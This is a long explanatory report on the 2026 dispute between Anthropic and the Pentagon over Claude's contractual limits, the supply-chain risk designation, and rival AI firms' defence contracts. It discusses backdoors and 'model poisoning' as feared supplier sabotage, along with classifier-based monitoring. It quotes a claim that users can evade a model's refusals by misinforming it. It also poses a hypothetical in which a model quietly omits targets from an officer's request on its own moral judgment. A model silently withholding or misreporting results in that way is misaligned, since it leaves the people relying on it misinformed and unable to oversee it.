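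Even if Michael's account is accurate, it describes an exception to one of the limits, which is much less than a role in approving operations. But he would have been right to reject it. A hypersonic missile can arrive within minutes, so an exception is of little use if an officer must first phone a company in San Francisco.

A written exception for missile defence would have avoided the call, but Michael wrote to Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". This is a little surprising, because the Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction when it waives senior review for supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Michael may have meant that the same software or launcher can often serve both purposes, which is true and would make an exception hard to write.

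The broader objection was that nobody can list every necessary exception in advance. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Suppose a contract allows Claude to help shoot down missiles, and an enemy attacks a base with a swarm of small boats while jamming the radio links to the base's remotely operated guns. The commander wants software to choose the targets. A lawyer would have to decide quickly whether targeting crewed boats counts as a "similar use". Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the commander would still have to obey the law of war and the Pentagon's own rules, but nobody would have to interpret Anthropic's rules.

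### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei, Heck and others from Anthropic on Tuesday 24 February. By then, relations had worsened further because of a report that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir about Claude's role in a military operation. The government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting, and the court relied on it.

Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. Amodei did not give way on the two limits, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by PBS.

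At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

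The Defense Production Act, which dates from the start of the Korean War in 1950, lets the president, among other things, make companies put national defence orders ahead of their other business. Since Anthropic's two limits existed only as contract terms, an order overriding them would not have required any change to the model. It was uncertain whether the act could be used this way. Albergotti, who thought this the most likely outcome, noted that Anthropic might sue, arguing that the situation did not justify using the act or that the act did not cover software.

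The Pentagon had reason to consider compelling Anthropic, despite Hegseth's remark about other suppliers, because Claude was one of very few AI models available for classified work. An official told Semafor that xAI's Grok had already been cleared for such work and that other companies were close to an agreement, but the Pentagon could not replace Claude overnight.

Judge Lin later counted the two threats against the government, reasoning that using the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a danger. The designation rested on the fear that Anthropic might sabotage its models. Michael told a podcast in March that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. If the Pentagon had believed this in February, threatening to force Anthropic to keep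 supplying the model would have been very strange.

On a more charitable reading, the Pentagon could both depend on Anthropic and distrust it. Hegseth presented the two measures as alternatives, and he may have meant to keep Claude if he could compel Anthropic and to remove it if he could not. That is a reasonable negotiating strategy, but it suggests that the Pentagon was mainly concerned with controlling the terms of use, not with sabotage. Lin cited the threat as one of her reasons for finding that the government's stated fear was not genuine. The appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld the second designation in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

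### Amodei's refusal

The two sides kept negotiating after the meeting. The Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Michael said that the offer included concessions (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). But on 26 February Amodei told him that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

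That day he also refused publicly, in a statement on Anthropic's website. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and that private companies do not. He said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. He said that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had never been part of the company's contracts with the Pentagon, and that he did not think they should be added now.

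Amodei also made Hegseth's threats public. He described the supply-chain designation as a label "reserved for US adversaries" that the government had never before applied to an American company. He wrote that the threats did not change Anthropic's position: "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", but said the company remained ready to continue its national security work. PC Gamer reported that Michael responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God-complex" who wanted personal control of the US military.

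## Late February and March 2026: the supply-chain risk designation

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Agencies that already depended on Claude, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

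Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later, about when his deadline ran out. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that it wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He wrote that Anthropic itself would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months and that the decision was final.

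Neither man cited a statute, as Judge Lin observed in her March order, reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. The Pentagon produced the legal documents over the next four working days:

- **Monday 2 March:** Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk from Anthropic.
- **Tuesday 3 March:** The Pentagon's heads of acquisition and information technology recommended a designation, attaching Michael's memorandum. Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes, section 3252 and section 4713, and wrote to several congressional committees.
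- **Wednesday 4 March:** Michael emailed Amodei in the morning about a possible deal. Later that day Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, one for each statute.
- **Thursday 5 March:** The chief information officer ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Anthropic's court brief dates this order a day later.

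The letters took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon, but they did not explain what the company had done to become a risk. Anthropic says it first saw the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, ten days after it went to court. Only one risk document in the file predated Hegseth's post, a contractor's background report of 26 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon alleged.

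Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the formal designation and Amodei's apology for a leaked memo in which he had criticised the administration. Anthropic challenged both designations in two separate courts on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The two statutes

Congress created the section 3252 power in the defence authorisation act for 2011. It was concerned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers, for example through counterfeit parts or malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

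Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. According to Anthropic's brief, the recent examples Congress had in mind were Kaspersky, a Russian security software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE.

The definitions differ in a few important words. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, which the statute calls a covered system, to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. Section 4713 has a similar list of acts against a product, but it has "any person" in place of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert." The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted the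 Section 4713 definition in its September opinion.

An American software company is plainly a "person", but the government has to argue that it is an "adversary". "Manipulate" may also cover more than "subvert". Anthropic replied that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", still describe secret and hostile acts. The two courts that later reached opposite results were therefore applying different definitions.

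Both statutes require the secretary to find in writing that national security makes the exclusion necessary, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". An ordinary cancellation of the contract could be such a measure. The procedures otherwise differ:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | The secretary consults procurement officials. Pentagon rules also require a joint recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. | The chief acquisition officer and chief information officer make a joint recommendation that includes a risk assessment. |
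| **Company's chance to respond** | The statute requires none before the decision. | The company gets notice and 30 days to reply, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. |
| **Possible exclusion** | The supplier's products, from covered systems and from technology bought for inclusion in them | The supplier, from contracts and subcontracts involving covered information technology |
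| **Court** | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

As a further safeguard, Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any such measure.

Michael, not the Under Secretary for Intelligence, wrote the risk assessment. He later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply-chain assessments of AI. He may well have known more about AI than the intelligence staff, but he was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, which made him a poor choice to judge whether the company was dangerous.

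Hegseth used section 4713's exception for urgent cases to skip the 30-day notice. According to Anthropic, he stated in his determination that the matter was urgent but did not explain why, and the letter of 4 March did not mention the exception.

These actions had little precedent. Lin found that the government had never applied the section 3252 label to an American company. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under section 4713 against anyone. The only public use it could find of the wider 2018 act was against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

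### The Michael memorandum

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, and Hegseth also relied on a memorandum by Michael for his section 4713 determination. Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" by their makers, and that Anthropic's behaviour in the negotiations had shown it might exploit this. He wrote that the danger had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat".

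Michael warned that the Pentagon "would be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor could mean a secret way for Anthropic to reach a model already in use, but on the undisputed evidence the company had no such access. It could also mean a behaviour trained into the model by Anthropic that appeared only in certain situations. This second kind of backdoor is at least possible, and it became the core of the government's case.

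**Interference during operations.** He also wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. In a court declaration of 17 March he still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually told the court that it was worried about "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might tamper with a new version before delivering it, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". Anthropic could have quickly corrected the original mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the memorandum before acting.

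Michael used "drift" to mean that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The Claude models on Pentagon networks do not change once installed, though some other AI systems keep learning from new data after release and can get worse as they do.

**Contract terms.** Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions would give it an "operational veto", which in itself met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. This argument is the weakest part of the memorandum. A restriction that a supplier writes openly into a contract is very different from sabotage or a hidden function. The Pentagon had good reasons to dislike the terms, but it could have declined to sign. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operations, which the company denies.

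**Conduct in the press.** Michael complained that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his view, its leaders had made this worse by questioning the use of Claude during active military operations. A supplier's conduct in a dispute can bear on how far to trust it, but public criticism is poor evidence of secret sabotage. As Anthropic argued, a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Michael's complaints also became some of Anthropic's best evidence that the government was punishing it for what it had said.

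The government later also cited the leaked memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their agreement. But the article that published the memo appeared on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and the court found no sign that officials had known about the memo before then.

### The government's concern at its strongest

The government has a better argument than Michael's about shutdowns and drift. It requires only that Anthropic act on its principles, not that the company be malicious.

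Nobody can examine a large language model's parameters and list everything it will do. Testers can only try it in a sample of situations and hope it behaves similarly in the rest. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei as saying that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

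Suppose Anthropic trains its next model to be more careful about harm to civilians, with no intention of harming soldiers. The model does well in the Pentagon's tests. Months later, an officer asks it to trace the movements of a militia whose fighters live among ordinary families. It leaves out two addresses because it rates the evidence against the people there, perhaps correctly, as too weak. The officer doesn't know anything is missing and plans a patrol past one of those houses.

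The government eventually made a similar case. Lawfare summarised its worry as "undisclosed guardrails" that would put the company's "private view of morality" into effect and could endanger soldiers and civilians. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon based its appeal brief on the opacity and speed of AI development and a breakdown of trust.

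But other developers also train their models to behave in certain ways and cannot fully predict the results. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The argument therefore depends on whether the Pentagon had reason to trust Anthropic less than its rivals. It had some reason, because Anthropic had strong moral views about particular military uses and had refused to allow them. A supplier without such views has less motive to build them into its product.

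The agencies, however, had used Claude since 2024 without recording any supply-chain concerns. The Pentagon said it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended changes, but it did not tell the court that it had found any.

The government's fear is consistent with keeping Claude for six more months, although Anthropic argued otherwise. If the danger lies in the next version, the tested version already installed can be safe enough to use for a while. But then the government had no reason to skip the 30-day notice, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and could have refused any update in the meantime.

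### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, two days after finishing his memorandum, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract. He thanked Amodei for being fast and said he had gone through the draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". Hegseth had signed the designation the day before, and the letters reached Anthropic later on 4 March.

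The government argued in its defence that it would have broken off the continuing talks if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out. Michael may have seen the designation as leverage, or as something the Pentagon could withdraw once Anthropic signed. "Running out of time" would fit either explanation, and negotiators often keep talking while they prepare for the talks to fail.

The email is still awkward for the government. If signing a contract would have made Anthropic an acceptable supplier, then a less intrusive way to deal with the risk existed, although Hegseth had certified the day before that none was reasonably available. If Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever it had agreed to, it is hard to see why Michael was seeking an agreement. The government took the second position in court, saying that its concern existed regardless of its contractual rights. But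 in February Hegseth had threatened to designate the company unless it accepted "all lawful uses", implying that an agreement would be enough.

### What the government could actually ban

Hegseth's post went much further than either statute. Taken literally, it meant that a company using Claude for its customer service chatbot could not also be a defence contractor. Amazon Web Services and Google each own at least 10 per cent of Anthropic, and both do business with the military. They would apparently have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

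At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers said that the Pentagon would not drop contractors for using Claude in unrelated work, but they refused to agree to a court order blocking the ban. They later conceded that the ban had no basis in statute and stopped defending it. In April, Reddy, Talati and Andrews (2026) told contractors in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit* that the ban had no legal effect. But Hegseth had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August. A cautious contractor had some reason to avoid Anthropic even if the ban had no legal effect, because the Pentagon can quietly give the next contract to someone else.

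Trump's order to the civilian agencies was also separate from the designations. Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other departments. The 2018 act allows government-wide exclusion orders through an interagency council, but the government had issued none against Anthropic as of April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

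A hypothetical example illustrates what contractors could still use Claude for. A company builds a command system for the Army, which is a covered system and uses Claude to summarise field reports. The company's accounts department also uses Claude to check timesheets and answer employees' questions about pay.

Under Hegseth's post, the company would have had to stop using Claude for both purposes or stop working for the military. Under the designations, it has to remove Claude from the command system, because Anthropic may not supply a covered system even as a subcontractor. It can keep using Claude for payroll, because its accounts department supplies nothing to the Army and the Pentagon's rules for section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. The government, as quoted by Anthropic, said that under section 4713 contractors may not use Anthropic's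 products "while working on Department contracts", which would not normally include paying their own staff.

The company's programmers are in a more doubtful position. They use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary commercial licence to write parts of the command system, but the finished product contains no Claude model. In the California case, the government's lawyers agreed that the section 3252 designation did not forbid this, although Wiley noted that the Pentagon could still ban it by other means. Under section 4713, the programmers would seem to be using Claude "while working on" a Pentagon contract. Reddy and colleagues took the section 4713 bar to cover only Pentagon work on covered systems, but the programmers are doing that kind of work. A careful company would probably have told them to use another tool.

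## February 2026 onwards: the agreements other AI companies signed

As Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic approached, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Axios pointed out that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other companies followed (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But on the afternoon of Friday 27 February, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might soon have its own agreement with the Pentagon. He announced the deal hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Goldman, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

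Altman wrote on X that the agreement included OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon had apparently accepted the same limits from OpenAI that it was punishing Anthropic for insisting on. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked how the Pentagon could suddenly accept these restrictions. The explanation is largely that the contract, as far as OpenAI has published it, promises less than Altman's announcement suggested.

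### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI published its account of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on 28 February. It lists three red lines: OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also quoted two paragraphs of the contract, and after heavy criticism it added two more clauses on 2 March.

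The quoted text opens with an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". These limits follow:

| Published term | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Restates existing rules |
| The model will not take other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Restates existing rules |
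| The Pentagon must test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as Directive 3000.09 requires | Restates Pentagon policy |
| Intelligence work must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and other named authorities | Restates the law |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Depends on "unconstrained" and "private" |
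| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of troops as police) and other laws permit | Restates the law |
| *2 March:* no intentional use for "domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Depends on "intentionally" and "surveillance" |
| *2 March:* no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data | Probably goes beyond existing law, but depends on "deliberate" |
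| *2 March:* no use by Pentagon intelligence agencies | Goes beyond existing law, but OpenAI has quoted no clause |

Restating a law in a contract has some value because it lets OpenAI treat a breach of the law as a breach of the contract, for which it says it could terminate the agreement. But such a term doesn't restrict lawful uses, which were what worried Anthropic.

The weapons clause is also much narrower than OpenAI's stated red line, which is that no one may use its models to direct autonomous weapons. The clause prohibits this only where a rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to decide on each attack. If a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself passed the Pentagon's reviews, the clause would not seem to prohibit using an OpenAI model in it.

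The first version of the surveillance terms had a similar gap. It protected only "private information", so it would not have covered location, web browsing or financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). When someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that this was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 government report on purchases of such data. The error matters because OpenAI relies on existing law to protect its red lines.

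### The amendment of 2 March

Altman went back to Emil Michael and asked to rework the contract. He told his staff that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on the Friday and that doing so had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI published the new clauses on Monday 2 March, though Axios' sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed them. A Pentagon official said the added language showed that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

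The amendment improves on the first version by mentioning "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which the first version left out. Its weakness is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because US agencies have long argued that when they collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners, the collection is incidental, not intentional. EFF, a digital rights group, made this objection soon after the amendment appeared. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thought "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defined domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

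Laperruque gave the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them. Under the amended terms, an officer could probably have an OpenAI model search the data for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the Pentagon could call whatever it learned about Americans incidental.

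It is less clear whether the amendment bars the officer from then asking the model about one of those Americans by name. Such a search looks deliberate, but the government has maintained for more than a decade that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The amendment also covers the "use" of purchased data, which supports OpenAI's case, but only where that use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring. The published text defines none of those terms. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political fund that receives some of its money from Anthropic.

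The exclusion of intelligence agencies could matter more than either clause, since agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency do much of the buying. OpenAI says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" the exclusion, and Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. According to OpenAI's web page, serving those agencies would require a "new agreement", while Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain. Mulligan said she would want to work with the National Security Agency "if the right safeguards were in place". Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run its requests.

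### What happens if the law or policy changes

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon's use of its systems must meet those standards even if the rules change. Directive 3000.09 is the only authority named in the published clauses that comes with a date, 25 January 2023. The weapons clause refers only to what law, regulation or policy "requires", so OpenAI's reading must rest on another part of the contract or on an interpretation that the Pentagon may not share.

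In June the White House ordered an update of the directive, so Hegseth could plausibly replace it with one that no longer requires realistic testing. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon would still have to test weapons that use OpenAI's models under the 2023 rules, but could skip the tests for weapons that use another company's model. If the contract follows current policy instead, OpenAI would lose this protection the day Hegseth signed the new directive.

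Freezing the current rules offers limited protection. The 2023 directive never prohibited autonomous weapons, and freezing the surveillance laws preserves the gap that lets agencies buy data without a warrant. The government can also change its interpretation of a law without changing the text. Tillipman observed that OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but that the agreement lasts only as long as the government keeps its current reading. If the government adopted a looser reading, OpenAI could contest it only after the use in question, possibly months or years later.

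Stricter rules are easier to deal with because the Pentagon may use the models only for lawful purposes. If Congress required warrants for purchased data, the Pentagon would have to comply whatever the contract said.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI said it would also rely on safeguards outside the contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that it controls. The stack includes classifiers, which are separate programs that check how people are using a model. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and use them to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI contrasted this approach with that of other AI developers, which it said had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies.

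That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, whose two limits are purely contractual. OpenAI would at least have a chance of noticing a violation if its safeguards work as described.

For weapons, OpenAI relies on the restriction to the cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed his own company's Pentagon deal gave this argument some support when he said that today's large language models are too slow and too big to build into something like a drone (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). But a model in a data centre can choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon over a radio link. Such a system would be vulnerable to jamming and delays, but it could still meet the directive's definition of autonomous.

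The safety stack could also conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. If the software blocks a lawful request, either OpenAI's discretion or the Pentagon's permission has to give way, and the published text doesn't specify which. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman read this as covering technical safeguards too. The White House memorandum in June went further.

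Altman seemed to recognise the problem. At a staff meeting in early March he said, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI announced them. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's policy lead for US national security, said on 4 March that their terms "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had allowed three months to settle technical mechanisms and specific uses. OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance therefore depended partly on measures it had not yet agreed with the Pentagon.

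OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. By then the misuse would already have happened, and ending the contract would also stop the acceptable uses. OpenAI's rights in a dispute depend partly on the type of contract it signed, which it has not disclosed. Under a prototype agreement like the one Anthropic received in 2025, OpenAI would have only the remedies it had negotiated.

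### Amodei's leaked memo

Within hours of the announcement, Amodei had sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo that discussed these safeguards. He wrote that such measures were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings, though not useless. The Information published the memo on 4 March.

His technical argument was that a model often lacks the facts that decide whether a use is acceptable, such as whether a human will review its output before someone fires a weapon, whether the records in front of it describe Americans or foreigners, and whether the people in them gave consent. He wrote that users can get around a refusal by "just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

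This is a good argument against relying on the model to police itself, or on classifiers that see only the same text. It is weaker against relying on cleared engineers who know what a project is for, if they really have that access. The argument also counts against Anthropic's own position, because a company that cannot monitor compliance with its contract can't catch a lying user either.

Amodei was dismissive of software that Palantir had offered to both Anthropic and OpenAI to block certain uses. He wrote that Palantir had assumed Anthropic merely had unhappy employees and needed something to placate them. But a person who knew OpenAI's plans said OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Pentagon business, so this criticism may not apply to its safeguards.

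Amodei also wrote in the memo that, near the end of the failed negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", the use Anthropic feared most. If that is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause on commercially acquired data three days after refusing Anthropic something similar. Public pressure may have changed its mind, or its lawyers may have been comfortable with OpenAI's wording because it bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", while Anthropic's phrase apparently covered the analysis itself.

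Amodei also accused Altman of "straight up lies" and of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund. Amodei called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch", although many of them had publicly supported Anthropic's limits.

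Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone the day after the leak, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also called it out of date, which was true at least of what it said about OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI amended the contract after he wrote the memo. He did not specifically withdraw the technical criticism or say which of his accusations he no longer believed.

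Altman replied only indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). OpenAI continued to oppose labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It had already told the government so and had asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms. On the day the memo leaked, LaRossa said OpenAI was working to have the label removed.

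### xAI, Google and the agreements of 1 May

xAI had reached a deal before OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who questioned Hegseth about all these contracts in a letter in July, cited a report from 23 February that Grok would go into classified systems (Warren, 2026). That was the day before Hegseth met Amodei, although some later articles place the deal after the break with Anthropic. xAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, according to Nolan. Whether it asked for any limits is unknown, because neither side has published the text. Altman told his staff that he assumed xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," but that was a competitor's guess.

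Google followed in late April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) cited a report that the Pentagon could use Google's models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The terms amended Google's existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026).

Under the reported wording, Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not" be used for, domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that these phrases put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A contract would normally say "shall not", whereas "should not" expresses a wish. "Appropriate" oversight is also close to the directive's standard, so an autonomous weapon that met the directive might well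 satisfy Google's wording too.

The agreement also reportedly gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models, and requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. For example, if an analyst asked Gemini to profile thousands of Americans from a purchased location file and the model refused, the government could require Google to change the setting, provided the use was lawful. OpenAI says it could leave its safeguard in place.

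Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Google's did not. He cautioned that parts of OpenAI's contract that outsiders have not read might undermine its assurances. Google said in a statement quoted by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that it remained committed to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

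On 1 May the Pentagon announced a much larger round of agreements. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first press release named seven companies and that Oracle joined later that day. The final version, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. The eight companies agreed to deploy their technology on networks at Impact Level 6 and the more restricted Impact Level 7, for "lawful operational use".

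The eight companies do not all supply the same thing. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not released a model to the public by July. It is therefore unclear whether a phrase like "lawful operational use" requires the same of each company.

The Pentagon said that using several suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. Its experience with Claude had given it good reason to avoid this. Officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited.

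In a letter of 6 July, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether the companies had identical terms, whether OpenAI's contract had changed since February and how xAI's earlier agreement differed. She complained that the Pentagon had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the agreements except that they allowed it to use the technology on classified systems for lawful operations. Only OpenAI's agreement has had clauses published by a party to it, and Mulligan had refused to share more, telling a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Outsiders' knowledge of Google's terms comes from leaks.

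### Staff protests at OpenAI and Google

Employees began to organise before OpenAI signed. More than 100 Google AI workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for Anthropic's two limits to apply to Gemini, The Decoder reported. In a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands on mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight. The letter had about 225 signatures when The Decoder covered it and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Some staff also supported Anthropic in court.

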